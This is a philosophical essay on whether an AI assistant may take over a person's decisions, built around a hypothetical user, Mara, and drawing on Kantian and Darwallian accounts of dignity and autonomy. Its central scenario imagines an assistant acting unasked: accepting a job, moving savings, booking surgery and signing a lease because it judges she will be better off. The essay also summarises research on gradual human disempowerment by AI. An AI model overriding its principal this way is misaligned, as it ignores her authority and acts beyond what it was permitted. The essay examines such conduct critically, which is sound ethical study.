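# Dignity and Well-Being as Grounds for Respecting a Person's Agency When an AI Could Decide for Them

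## What it means to hand one's decisions to an AI

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about why people should be free to run their own lives. The tradition centered on Immanuel Kant bases this freedom on the dignity people have as persons, while another, which includes utilitarianism, bases it on how well people's lives go. Both recommend much the same conduct towards a competent adult as long as she is the best judge of her own affairs. Their recommendations differ when someone else, or an AI system, could reliably choose better for her than she does.

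### Mara and her assistant

Mara, an invented character, is thirty-six and keeps the accounts of a small furniture firm. A larger company in another city has offered her a job. She also has some savings to invest, a damaged knee that needs either surgery or long physiotherapy, and a lease that ends in the spring. Her AI assistant knows her history, finances and medical file, and could make all four decisions for her. Suppose that in ten years Mara would judge the job, investments, treatment and home it chose to be better than the ones she would have picked.

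This is a large assumption. Mara lives only one of the two lives, so in practice she could never compare them, and an assistant that ran her affairs for ten years might teach her to like whatever it gave her. The example sets both worries aside and assumes that the assistant is reliable and honest and does nothing to shape her later opinions. Her judgement covers only the results and leaves open how she would feel about not having chosen them. The case has four versions.

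1. Advice. The assistant recommends a job, a portfolio, a treatment and a flat, and gives its reasons. Mara decides.
2. Delegation. Mara tells the assistant to decide for her. She can take any of the decisions back whenever she likes.
3. The binding arrangement. Mara asks for an arrangement that she cannot undo. From then on the assistant decides where she works and lives, how she invests and which treatment she has, and her later protests change nothing.
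4. The unasked takeover. Mara has asked for nothing. The assistant accepts the job, moves the money, books the operation and signs the lease, because it has worked out that her life will go better that way.

"Takeover" here means only that an AI comes to make a person's decisions, whether or not the person asked it to, so delegation and the binding arrangement are takeovers too. None of these takeovers involves force. In all four versions, Mara is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts.

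Advice and delegation are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that AI decision-support systems mostly lack the warning signs that come with other tools. Damage to a shovel is visible, and radiologists learn how scans can go wrong, but the user of an AI system often cannot tell a sound output from a faulty one and so does not know when to question it. If Mara approves every recommendation without reading the reasons, she is no longer using her power to overrule the system.

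### The terms

Agency covers both the capacity to form and act on one's own decisions and the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* draws the same distinction, defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act and "agency" as the exercise of that capacity. When the assistant signs a lease for Mara without telling her, she loses one exercise of her agency but keeps the capacity. After ten years of making no choices, though, her capacity might weaken too.

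On the standard philosophical account, exercising agency means acting intentionally, and an act can be intentional under one description but not another. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who intentionally turns on a light and, without meaning to, alerts a burglar. Similarly, Mara exercises her agency when she intentionally puts the assistant in charge of her housing, but she does not exercise it over where she lives, because she does not intentionally choose the third-floor flat by the canal. Some people say that delegating is itself a free choice, and others say that the delegator has stopped choosing. Both may be right, because they are talking about different choices.

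Philosophers also distinguish the agency of persons from the simpler agency of animals. Harry Frankfurt argued that only persons reflect on their own motives and form desires about them. Mara, for example, may want the larger salary and also wish that money motivated her less. This reflective agency matters most to modern Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard, who think persons command respect because they are capable of self-reflection.

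Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most accounts require competence (the ability to reason and some self-control) and authenticity, meaning that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense her own. Autonomy therefore requires more than agency. If months of slanted news summaries had given Mara her taste for large employers, she would exercise her agency in taking the new job but still fall short of autonomy.

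Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. Under the binding arrangement, Mara would keep the capacity, at least at first, but lose the condition in the four matters she handed over. Whether she would still have the rights is an open question. Philosophers also disagree about whether she would be living autonomously. Some look only at how a choice came about, so they accept that a life under another's command can be autonomous if the person entered it freely and on reflection. Others require continuing independence from other people's control, however free the original choice was. Critics of this stricter view usually object that it builds a particular picture of the good life into a concept that was supposed to be neutral.

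Kant's "autonomy of the will" is narrower than any of this, because it is the will's capacity to impose the moral law on itself. Mara doesn't need the moral law to choose between two flats, so a Kantian who wants others to respect her choice has to explain how respect for that capacity extends to her capacity to make everyday choices.

People can also be autonomous in one part of life and not in another. Buijsman and his co-authors think a programmer who produces better code with an AI's help may have no reason to regret losing some ability to code unaided. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values far more serious. Most of what Mara would hand over involves this more serious loss. Picking an index fund is close to arithmetic, but how much risk to live with depends on her values, as does the choice between months of exercises and a week in hospital.

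Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Something has intrinsic value for a person if it is good for her in itself, and instrumental value if it is good only for what it leads to. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth, the standard example of something with instrumental value. Mara's new salary has instrumental value because it pays for things, while the pleasure she takes in her work may be good for her in itself.

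Philosophers disagree about what is intrinsically good for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into three families. Hedonists count only pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists count the satisfaction of the person's desires. Objective list theorists count things like friendship and knowledge, which on many versions benefit people whether or not they want them. Mara's later judgement is good evidence about her well-being on any of these theories, but it is not the same thing. A hedonist, for example, could hold that she misremembers how pleasant the years were.

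Finally, a constraint is a rule against doing something oneself, even when breaking it would bring about better results. If there is a constraint against overriding a competent adult's decisions, the assistant may not sign the lease behind Mara's back, however good the flat is. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that some philosophers treat constraints as absolute and others allow a person to break one to avert a catastrophe. They also use the word only for restrictions that do not arise from special relationships. A constraint would therefore bind a stranger's AI as firmly as Mara's own assistant, and anything the assistant owes Mara because it is her assistant, as a lawyer owes loyalty to a client, would be an additional duty.

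### Two views of why agency matters

On a dignity-based view, others must respect Mara's agency because she is a person, whatever the effect on her well-being. Dignity here means a worth that nothing else can equal or replace. Kantians trace it to the capacity for self-government, and they hold that everyone with this capacity is owed the same respect because it depends on nothing particular about its owner. Mara's claim to decide about her knee is therefore no weaker if she is mediocre at choosing treatments, or if the assistant is proven to choose better. Advice is acceptable on this view, but the unasked takeover wrongs her even if she ends up glad of it. The binding arrangement is a difficult case, because Mara exercises her agency in asking for it and would have much less left to exercise afterwards.

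On a welfare-based view, Mara's agency matters only as a means to her well-being or as a part of it. This view rests on welfarism, the broader doctrine that every moral reason ultimately derives its force from somebody's well-being. If agency is only a means, it matters much less in this example, because the assistant secures the better job and the better treatment more reliably than Mara does. If agency is part of her well-being, she loses something in the takeover even when everything else improves. Philosophers such as James Griffin and Connie Rosati hold that living one's own life, in an informed and reflective way, is good for a person in itself. Their position gives the welfare-based view a real objection to the takeover, but a large enough improvement in her job, home and knee could outweigh it, whereas on the dignity-based view no improvement could.

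A theory of well-being does not by itself settle what others may do to a person. Someone could believe that Mara is badly mistaken about what is good for her and still oppose all paternalism, which is putting one's own judgement in place of a person's, for that person's good, in a matter that is hers to decide. On some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to this combination. A view is welfare-based in the present sense because of its account of why her agency counts, and its defender can still favour strict rules against interference if those rules promote well-being.

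### What Mara may do and what the assistant may do

The four versions raise two moral questions. May Mara give up her agency? And may the assistant trade her agency for better results?

The question about Mara arises in both delegation and the binding arrangement. It is harder in the binding arrangement because she gives up her right to decide, whereas in delegation she keeps the right but chooses not to use it (she waives it). The question about the assistant is most pressing in the unasked takeover, because Mara has agreed to nothing. It also arises in the binding arrangement, because someone must accept the authority she offers. The two questions can have different answers. Mara might be within her rights to ask for the arrangement while the assistant ought to refuse it, much as a doctor may refuse an operation that a patient is free to request. Mara might also be wrong to ask, for example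 because she would be failing in a duty to herself, without that entitling anyone else to stop her.

### Why a faithful assistant does not settle the matter

Much work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their designers or users intend. Achieving it would not settle either question. In the binding arrangement, the assistant does exactly what Mara intends, but her intention is what is in dispute. In the unasked takeover, it may serve her aims perfectly, if those aims are a good job, a sound knee and a pleasant home. But it disregards her standing as the one who decides, which is not part of an instruction to get her the best results.

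The same gap appears on the scale of a society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. These institutions now serve human preferences partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human participation. Both the steering and the need for participation weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought in one role after another. Losses in one domain speed up losses in the next, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and the end state could be effectively irreversible. This could happen without anyone intending it, because people and firms follow their local incentives and each AI system pursues the goal it has. Aligning every system with its designers' wishes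 would therefore not be enough to prevent it. An assistant that took over Mara's job search, then her savings, then her housing would faithfully carry out a few of these many handovers. The argument is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind such scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Severe cases look rare in present-day use, since *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found serious potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude.

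Most of the alarm about gradual disempowerment is that it would lead to institutions that no longer serve people. Mara's case sets that worry aside by assuming good results. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) makes the same assumption for everyone, imagining an AI that acts in humanity's best interests while people still lose their autonomy. He compares this to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement that puts an adult who cannot manage her own affairs under a guardian. People would then have to choose between submitting and asserting their agency with worse outcomes. Krook holds that no reward can compensate for the loss, and he supports this by citing American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy, which nobody now accepts as a defence of slavery.

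Krook's comparison to slavery supports less than he needs. Slavery was violent and imposed, so it resembles the unrequested takeover far more than the arrangements Mara requests. Krook also argues that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy. If he is right, slavery and guardianship by a benevolent AI both reduce well-being, and a welfare-based objection applies to both without any appeal to dignity. His claim that no reward could compensate is stronger, because it has to hold even for a person who really would be happier, and he lists it among his assumptions.

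## Kant's argument that rational agency has dignity and no price

People would trade most of the things they value for something else. Mara, for example, would give up a view of the canal for a lower rent. Defenders of the dignity-based view have to explain why her authority over her own life is different. The most influential explanation comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Scholars cite it by the volume and page of the standard German edition, so 4:428 means volume 4, page 428.

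### The steps of the argument

The argument runs from 4:428 to 4:436. It concerns rational beings in general, and human beings fall under it because they are rational.

1. The things people want have worth only because people want them. If nobody had the needs and desires that a flat satisfies, the flat would be worth nothing (4:428).
2. If all worth were conditional in this way, reason could find no supreme principle of action that holds for everyone (4:428).
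3. So if there is a categorical imperative, a command that binds people whatever they happen to want, something must have worth unconditionally. Kant calls it an end in itself, meaning that nobody may treat it merely as a means to something else (4:428).
4. Every human being necessarily thinks of her own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being does the same, on the same rational ground, so rational nature is an end in itself for everyone (4:429).
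5. A thing with a price has an equivalent that could take its place. A thing above all price, with no equivalent, has dignity. Whatever makes a being an end in itself has dignity, because its worth does not depend on anyone's needs or tastes (4:434–435).
6. What makes a rational being an end in itself is its ability to give itself the moral law, instead of taking its law from its desires or from an outside authority. This ability is autonomy of the will, which is therefore the ground of dignity (4:435–436).

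The claim that rational nature is an end in itself leads to the Formula of Humanity, the rule that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Because of the word "merely", the furniture firm does Mara no wrong by using her as a means to accurate accounts, as long as it also treats her as someone with ends of her own.

The argument is conditional. Kant admits at 4:431 that he has not yet shown that anything commands categorically, and he labels his claim about how other rational beings see themselves a postulate, which the last part of the book is supposed to support. A utilitarian can also object at the start that happiness is good unconditionally, whereas Kant thinks it is good only when a good will accompanies it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, traces Kant's view mainly to desert, since he says that an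 impartial observer could take no delight in the unbroken prosperity of someone without a good will. Anyone who doesn't share that reaction has less reason to accept the rest of the argument.

Kant says that skill and industry have a market price, and that wit and imagination have an "affective" price, which depends on taste. Keeping promises and helping others on principle, however, have inner worth (4:435). The assistant is better than Mara only at picking flats, which is a skill and so has a market price, whoever has it.

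The same passage gives dignity to humanity only "insofar as it is capable of morality", so Kantians still have to explain why Mara's choice between two flats deserves respect. Kant connects the moral capacity to everyday choices in two ways. Rational beings differ from the rest of nature by setting themselves ends (4:437), and people who take someone seriously as an end in itself must make her ends their own as far as they can (4:430). The same Mara who can bind herself by the moral law wants to live near the canal, and it would be odd to honor her as a lawgiver while disregarding her plans. In Kant's example of the lying promise, a borrower who falsely promises to repay uses the lender in a way that the lender could not possibly agree to. The unasked takeover is a less clear case, because Mara does want a good flat. But she has had no chance to agree to the assistant's method, which works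 only because nobody asks her.

### Korsgaard's argument from the power to set ends

Kant says little to support the claim that everyone must regard herself as an end in itself. The most discussed attempt to support it starts from ordinary action. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, reasons that a rational person pursues an end only if she takes it to be good. But most ends are just things people happen to want, and wanting something does not make it good. The person must therefore suppose that her own rational choice gives the end its value, and in doing so she values herself. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes an earlier and bolder version of the argument, in which "the unconditioned condition of the goodness of anything is rational nature".

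Suppose Mara spends an evening comparing physiotherapists. She treats walking without pain as worth the trouble because it matters to her. According to Korsgaard, she thereby claims a standing to make her ends count, much like a citizen's right to vote. The comparison is meant to explain why people cannot value only their own power of choice. A citizen who says that citizenship gives her a vote cannot sensibly deny that it gives her fellow citizens one too, although she could prize her own intelligence and care nothing for anyone else's. Likewise, if Mara's capacity to set ends gives her standing, it gives the same standing to everyone who has that capacity.

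Korsgaard's argument is doubtful as a reading of Kant. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant works backwards at 4:428 from valuable things to the source of their value. He thinks Kant is only surveying candidates for an objective end. The text supports him fairly well, since Kant considers the objects of desire, then the desires themselves, then beings without reason, and settles on persons. Korsgaard's argument could still be sound even if Kant never made it.

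Langton argues that the source of something good need not itself be good, as chicken manure produces good roses. She also raises the case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in 1791 in despair after a love affair had ended. Von Herbert had come to value nothing, including herself. Korsgaard had concluded in earlier work that people confer value even on themselves. Langton argues that if this were true, von Herbert would have had no value left. On Langton's reading, Kant would have told von Herbert that her worth did not depend on her valuing anything.

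Korsgaard has a good answer to the manure objection. She no longer relies on the general principle that whatever gives value must have it. She now holds that to value a person is to treat what that person chooses or needs as mattering, so anyone who treats her own aims as mattering because they are hers already values herself. Langton herself mentions a related defense by Allen Wood, who compares rational nature to an authority. People who treat a recommendation as authoritative must respect the authority it came from, but manure has no authority over what counts as a good rose.

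Von Herbert's case is harder. Probably the best reply is that her standing never depended on her state of mind. Everyone else who acts claims standing on a ground that applies equally to her, so they must recognize her standing too. This reply settles what others owed von Herbert, but it gives Korsgaard little to say to von Herbert herself. It may be enough for judging the assistant, because that question is about what others owe Mara.

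The argument's first steps have a bigger weakness. If painless walking is simply good, Mara can take it to be good without believing that she has any power to make it so. *The Value of Humanity* makes the related point that the argument relies heavily on Korsgaard's separate case against realism, the view that some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, reports a further objection from Paul Guyer. Even if nobody can be a rational agent without valuing rational agency, someone could ask why she should care about being one. A Korsgaardian can answer that a person who asks for reasons to care is already acting as a rational agent. But this shows only that she cannot avoid valuing rational agency, and Guyer is asking whether it has objective value.

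Erkan believes that these objections don't apply to a modified version that treats autonomy as partly a matter of a person's relations to others. He also explains that opponents of paternalism need some such account to say what a paternalist fails to value. Langton's realism could also supply one, if we accept the unconditional worth of persons as a fact with no further explanation.

### Sensen's reading of dignity as a rank

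In *Kant on Human Dignity* (2011), the Kant scholar Oliver Sensen argues that "dignity" refers to the rank human beings hold above the rest of nature because of their freedom and capacity for morality. He rejects the assumption that dignity is a valuable property that explains why people deserve respect. In his view, others may not use people because the categorical imperative directly forbids it, not because of their rank. Calling people absolutely valuable is only another way of expressing what the imperative commands.

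Some of Kant's wording supports Sensen's reading. At 4:438 Kant explains dignity as a "prerogative" over all mere beings of nature, and at 4:436 he writes that nothing has any worth except the worth the law determines for it, which seems to make value depend on the law. Two other passages fit that reading less easily, since Kant equates dignity with inner worth at 4:435 and appears to say at 4:428 that the categorical imperative needs something of absolute worth as its ground. Sensen can take "worth" in both passages as shorthand for what reason commands people to value, but this is not the most natural reading of 4:428.

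The rank reading avoids positing a special property that no one can observe, but it gives a skeptic less of an answer. A skeptic who asks why they should respect Mara's decisions is told that reason commands it, and if they ask why they should accept that command, the answer cannot be Mara's dignity. In practice, both readings forbid the assistant from doing the same things. Korsgaard's comparison with voting rights also brings her close to Sensen's view, because a right to vote is more like a rank than a precious object.

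### Why dignity calls for respect and not for more of it

Kant argues at 4:437 that people honor rational nature by never acting against it, not by seeking as much of it as possible. Rational nature is an end in itself, so it already exists and is not a goal for anyone to bring about.

Suppose Mara is about to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. If it fails, she will have far fewer options for years. An assistant that tried to maximize her exercise of agency would block the transfer, giving up one decision now for many later. For Kant, this would wrong her, however many decisions it preserved. Similarly, an election official who destroyed one ballot to raise turnout at the next election would fail to respect the right to vote.

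Because Mara's standing as the one who decides has "no equivalent," the assistant cannot make up for overriding her by getting her a better flat. Nor can it justify overriding her because ten other clients will decide more freely as a result. The ease of replacing her with someone equally rational would not justify it either, because dignity makes persons, unlike things, irreplaceable.

Some things connected with Mara's agency still have a price in Kant's sense. Viewing flats takes up an afternoon, and she may reasonably decide to go swimming instead. Kant also counts furthering other people's ends as a duty (4:430), so Mara's well-being matters to a Kantian too. He would want the assistant to find her a good home, within the limits her dignity sets.

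The ban on trading dignity also gives little help when two people's claims conflict. If Mara and her brother jointly own a house and disagree about selling it, neither's dignity outweighs the other's. The Formula of Humanity rules out tricking either of them but does not determine who makes the final decision.

### What delegation violates

Kant writes that the dignity of humanity consists in the capacity to give universal law (4:440). Mara keeps her capacities while she is asleep, and she would keep this one while the assistant chose her flat. It is therefore not obvious that any takeover damages what has dignity.

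One answer is that a person's capacity for agency can be wronged without being damaged. A lender who falls for a false promise can reason as well the next day as he could before, but the borrower has still treated him as a mere means. Korsgaard compares force to taking away a person's vote, and coercion and deception to tampering with her ballot. The person is still a citizen in each case, which is why she has a complaint. Taking over Mara's choice unasked disregards her standing in the same way. (Stephen Darwall has built a theory of respect around claims of this sort.) On this answer, delegation in itself does not violate her agency, because she decides who will choose the flat and can change her mind.

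Others might say that dignity belongs to the exercise of agency, so that Mara gives up something priceless with every decision she hands over. Kant offers some support for this view. Korsgaard notes that 4:435 could mean either that rational beings are ends in themselves only if they act morally or that they are ends in themselves only if they are able to act morally. She thinks Kant believed both, but adds that nobody can be certain of another person's moral character, so the first claim never entitles anyone to treat an apparently bad person as a mere means. In *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, Dean doubts that rational capacity without a good will is enough to make someone an end in itself, given the rest of the *Groundwork*.

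Yet the exercise of agency that matters in this debate is acting morally, and Mara does nothing immoral by letting someone else compare leases. If every exercise of agency had dignity, she would lose something beyond price whenever a bus driver chose the route, and the owner of the furniture firm would lose it whenever she did his books. People delegate all the time without any apparent loss of dignity, so this answer would make far too much ordinary delegation objectionable.

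The third answer concerns disuse. After ten years of letting the assistant decide, Mara might find it hard to decide anything. Kant holds that a person who neglects her talents may still preserve humanity in herself but does nothing to further it (4:430). He calls the duty to develop one's talents meritorious, and it is less strict than the duties not to destroy oneself or deceive others. At 4:429, by contrast, he says that no one may maim, corrupt or kill the human being in her own person. So if Mara merely got worse at reading leases, she would have neglected a talent, but if she could no longer form her own view about anything, she would have come close to destroying what Kant tells her to preserve. Korsgaard accommodates such duties by treating a person's standing as something she must take care of, much as a conscientious voter keeps informed and does not turn up drunk at the polls.

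Disuse is a real concern, but only for some of Mara's decisions. The capacity that has dignity is the capacity for moral self-government, and choosing index funds probably does little to maintain it. She would risk more by also letting the assistant decide how early to warn her employer that she is leaving, or whether to help her brother with his debts. Kant's remarks elsewhere about servility and about thinking for oneself support the same conclusion.

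Disuse of Mara's abilities cannot explain why the unasked takeover is wrong, either, because the assistant wrongs her the first time it signs a lease without her knowledge, when her abilities are as good as ever. Both cases are best explained by a theory on which others must respect the standing that her capacity gives her, while she may have a looser duty to maintain that capacity. A Kantian who holds this theory can accept delegation and still worry about its extent.

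George Kateb, whom Killmister discusses in *Autonomy and Dignity*, holds a version of the capacity view. He thinks people whom others have degraded can lose, through no fault of their own, the features for which we ascribe dignity to them. If dignity disappeared along with the capacity, an assistant that completely destroyed Mara's agency would also remove the ground for any later complaint on her behalf. Kateb could reply that the assistant wronged her while it was doing the damage. Even so, it would be strange if she had a weaker claim to respect after losing all of her agency than after losing part of it.

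### Macklin's objection that dignity adds nothing

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept because it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. In her view, medical ethicists who ask doctors to respect patients' dignity are asking for things like informed consent. If she is right, someone who objects to the takeover on grounds of dignity could simply say that the assistant ignored Mara's right to decide.

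Several readers wrote in to disagree, and Killmister quotes some of them. One observed that patients who are humiliated do not complain that their autonomy was not respected. Another wrote that washing dying people and moistening their mouths honors their dignity even when they have no autonomy left. Killmister thinks such examples often involve a different idea of dignity, which she calls dignity as bearing. A person has it when she can keep up the standards she would be ashamed to break. The sense associated with Kant is dignity as inner worth.

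The two can occur separately from each other and from the right to decide. An assistant might leave every choice to Mara and still humiliate her, say by reading her worst financial mistakes aloud to her surgeon. It might also make all her decisions for her with perfect tact. Killmister instead finds a causal connection between bearing and autonomy. A hospital patient who intends to cover herself cannot do so in a gown that opens at the back, so she loses dignity when no one helps her carry out that intention. Humiliation in turn reduces self-respect, and with it the motivation to act on one's own plans. This gives the assistant a reason to be careful about how it treats Mara, but it does not explain what is wrong with courteously making her decisions for her.

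The letters therefore show that "dignity" has more uses than Macklin allowed, but not that Kant's use adds anything. Kantians have to explain what inner worth contributes, and their best answer is that it gives the right to decide enough weight that no gain in health or money can justify overriding it. Macklin could accept this and build the same weight into "respect for autonomy", which would keep the Kantian view without the word "dignity". Sensen would have little reason to object, since he does not use dignity to justify respect.

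### Infants and people with severe cognitive impairments

An older worry about Kant is that newborns and some adults with severe cognitive impairments cannot give themselves laws, so they seem to have no dignity if dignity rests on that ability. Killmister considers this reason enough to stop grounding dignity in autonomy, and she plausibly explains how the problem arises. Philosophers developed demanding standards for autonomy to decide who can give valid consent and who should be free from paternalism. High standards make sense for those purposes, because it is dangerous to let someone who cannot govern herself make large financial decisions or to assume that she can consent to sex. Nothing similar justifies a high standard for mattering morally. Lowering the standard until every human being meets it would help, but the ability it required would hardly count as autonomy.

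Some philosophers argue that every human being has dignity because autonomy belongs to human nature, even if a particular individual lacks it. They then have to explain why an individual's worth should depend on what other members of her species can do. Basing dignity on the potential for autonomy would include healthy infants but exclude people who will never develop it.

Korsgaard instead distinguishes two ways of being an end in itself and thinks Kant noticed only one of them. The one he noticed is having the standing to make one's choices count, which requires reason. The other is being a creature whose good matters, and Korsgaard believes that people claim this status for themselves whenever they treat their own comfort or freedom from pain as worth pursuing. Animals also have a good of their own, so she counts them as ends in themselves, and the same reasoning covers babies. Kahn, in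 *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, objects that people might value their animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being, in which case nothing follows about creatures without reason. That possibility is hard to rule out, though it is also hard to believe that a person's toothache matters only because that person can reason.

If Korsgaard's extension works, it protects a baby's interests without giving the baby authority over decisions, which seems right. It also means that a complete Kantian theory must include concern for well-being as well as respect for choice, and that the ban on trading agency for better results protects only those with the relevant capacity, which Mara plainly has.

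### The religious account

This problem does not arise in Catholic teaching, which holds that human beings have dignity because God created them in his image. Catholic thinkers have often counted reason and freedom as part of that image, but on this view a person who cannot use them has no less dignity. The Vatican's doctrinal office said so explicitly in *Dignitas infinita* (2024), which rejected the proposal to reserve dignity for those capable of reasoning. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, belongs to the same tradition.

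This account includes newborns and patients in comas without adjustment, and Mara could not lose her dignity however little she used her ability to choose. But it is harder to explain why her decisions deserve respect, since a being can bear God's image without making decisions. The Second Vatican Council connected dignity to choice in *Gaudium et spes* (1965), which teaches that human dignity requires people to act from knowing and free choice. Kant instead grounds dignity in a kind of freedom. On both accounts, it would be wrong for an AI to take over Mara's decisions unasked.

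Only people who share the faith will accept the religious premise, while Kant meant his argument for any rational being. The two views may also differ on what Mara is allowed to do with her own agency. Kant thinks she has a duty to the humanity in her own person not to destroy her agency, and he denies that anyone can contract herself into slavery. A Catholic would add that her freedom is a gift from God and that she is accountable to him for how she uses it, so her consent to the binding arrangement would not settle whether she had the right to give it.

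## Autonomy as a claim on others

On the Catholic account, Mara is accountable to God for how she uses her freedom, while the American philosopher Stephen Darwall writes about the accountability people owe to one another. He thinks part of a person's dignity is her authority to demand that others let her make her own choices, and to hold them to account if they don't. Darwall adds to Kant's argument that persons have a worth beyond price by explaining what Mara can say to anyone who disregards that worth, and why they have to listen.

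### Four ways in which autonomy can matter

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, separates this demand from three other ways of valuing autonomy.

Autonomy can benefit the person who has it, and this welfare-based view takes two forms. A hedonist in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham can value autonomy as a means to pleasure, while Mill seems to have thought it is itself part of a happy life.

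Someone might also think that autonomous lives make the world better, whether or not they benefit the people who live them. On this view, autonomy is part of what makes outcomes good, and everyone has the same reason to bring about more of it. An assistant that reasoned this way would count the lease it signed for Mara as one loss of autonomy, and could weigh that loss against choices it had made possible for her or for anyone else.

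Autonomy can also have personal value, the value something has to a person because she cares about it. Darwall's example is an environmentalist who works for results that will come long after her death. She can hardly benefit from them as much as she cares about them. Mara might likewise care about finding her own home, and accept a worse flat to do so. If she doesn't care about it, the takeover destroys no personal value.

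Mara's demand that others let her decide does not depend on whether deciding benefits or interests her. She may find flat-hunting tedious and be no happier for having done it, but she can still object if others choose a flat for her without asking.

Darwall thinks this demand also explains why personal value matters to other people. People normally value things for their features, so it is puzzling that one person's merely caring about something should give everyone else an extra reason. He answers that others owe weight to what she cares about because they owe respect to her. Mara's preference for the canal counts even if the canal is no prettier than the park. Darwall conjectures that the same thought lies behind the shift among utilitarians from maximizing pleasure to maximizing satisfied preferences. What people want is a poor guide to what is good for them, but counting everyone's preferences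 resembles giving everyone a vote.

### The daughter and the broccoli

When a small child refuses a healthy food, her parents may properly think only about her welfare. They should consider how unpleasant she will find it, but her protest carries little or no weight of its own. Darwall imagines the same daughter coming home in middle age. Now her will should govern what she eats, and it would be objectionable for her parents even to keep urging her to eat broccoli after she has said no.

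A defender of the welfare-based view can explain the difference by saying that adults benefit from running their own lives in a way that toddlers don't. Darwall accepts this, and the parents in his example take that benefit fully into account. They weigh it against the good of eating green vegetables and conclude that their daughter will be better off if they pester her into eating them. He thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that even if they were right about her welfare, they would have failed to respect her authority to decide. He takes that failure to be the main thing wrong with paternalism.

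The daughter can ask her parents to stop in two ways. She can argue that leaving her alone would be better for her, which offers them evidence they may check against what they know about nutrition. Or she can demand that they stop, which gives them a reason based on her authority to make the demand and makes them answerable to her. Anyone may blame the parents for ignoring her, but she has a special standing to complain, which they might recognize by apologizing to her. Darwall calls such reasons "second-personal" because they exist only where one person can address a demand to another.

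The two approaches differ most clearly when the other party is the better judge. If Mara says that the third-floor flat will be damp, but the assistant has a year of humidity readings that suggest otherwise, it should trust the readings over her. Beliefs have to fit the facts, so a person's word about the facts should count only as far as she is reliable. But when Mara demands to choose her own flat, she is making a claim on the assistant rather than a prediction about flats, so a record of excellent predictions cannot refute her. On Darwall's account, a practical claim keeps its force even when the person who makes it is bad at telling what is valuable.

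The broccoli case is limited as evidence because the stakes are tiny and everyone has met well-meaning relatives who were wrong. A welfarist can say that readers object out of a habit formed in ordinary cases, where interference usually backfires, and that they never really believe these parents are right. Mara's knee is a harder test. Some people will feel less sure that her refusal should stand if it means ten years of pain, and their objection to interference probably rested partly on welfare all along. Others will feel just as sure, and Darwall's diagnosis fits them better.

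### Interfering with one person to protect another

Darwall uses a case with three people to show that honoring a claim differs from promoting a value. Suppose you could interfere with A's autonomy, and the shock of seeing you do it would stop B from interfering with C in exactly the same way. There will be one interference whatever you do. If only the total amount of interference matters, you have no more reason to leave A alone than to interfere. Yet A can demand that you not interfere with him, and you would violate that demand if you did. If B interferes with C, C's complaint is against B.

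The claim therefore requires each agent not to interfere with anyone's autonomy, which is different from requiring each agent to minimize interference overall. Suppose that Mara's assistant could sign her lease unasked, and that the resulting outcry would make another company drop its plan to have its assistant do the same to a man named Tomas. An assistant that aimed to minimize interference would be indifferent between signing and not signing. If signing would also spare a second customer, it would sign. On Darwall's account, Mara would still have a claim against its signing, because her claim is about what this assistant and the people behind it may do to her.

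The example establishes that claims and values have different structures, but not how easily a claim can be outweighed. Darwall notes that both rules can be read as giving reasons that count but don't always prevail, so a claim might be outweighed if a thousand customers stood to be spared.

### Shiffrin and Groll on what paternalism gets wrong

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that people misdescribe paternalism when they call it a restriction of liberty for the person's own good. As Darwall reports her view, the trouble with paternalism is that a would-be trustee substitutes his judgement for the other person's and so fails to treat her as an equal. Shiffrin also dropped the usual requirement that the paternalist care about the person's welfare. He need only act on the grounds that he knows better, or could do better, in a matter the person has the authority to handle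 herself.

This describes the unasked takeover well. The assistant takes few options away from Mara, since she could sublet the flat and look for another, and it may not be concerned for her at all. On Shiffrin's account, its makers could not defend it by saying that it only pursued her own goals, a low rent and a view of water, and was better at reaching them, because finding the means to her ends was also Mara's business.

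In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) asks what it takes to give a person's will its proper place. His first example is Bob, who needs a feeding tube to survive after a stroke, but refuses it, understanding the risks and benefits. A doctor who operates anyway may have taken his refusal very seriously but decided that other considerations outweighed it. Groll thinks her mistake is treating the refusal as something to be weighed. A competent patient's refusal works like an order, and is meant to exclude considerations of the patient's own good from the doctor's deliberation. Groll calls a will that settles a matter in this way "structurally decisive".

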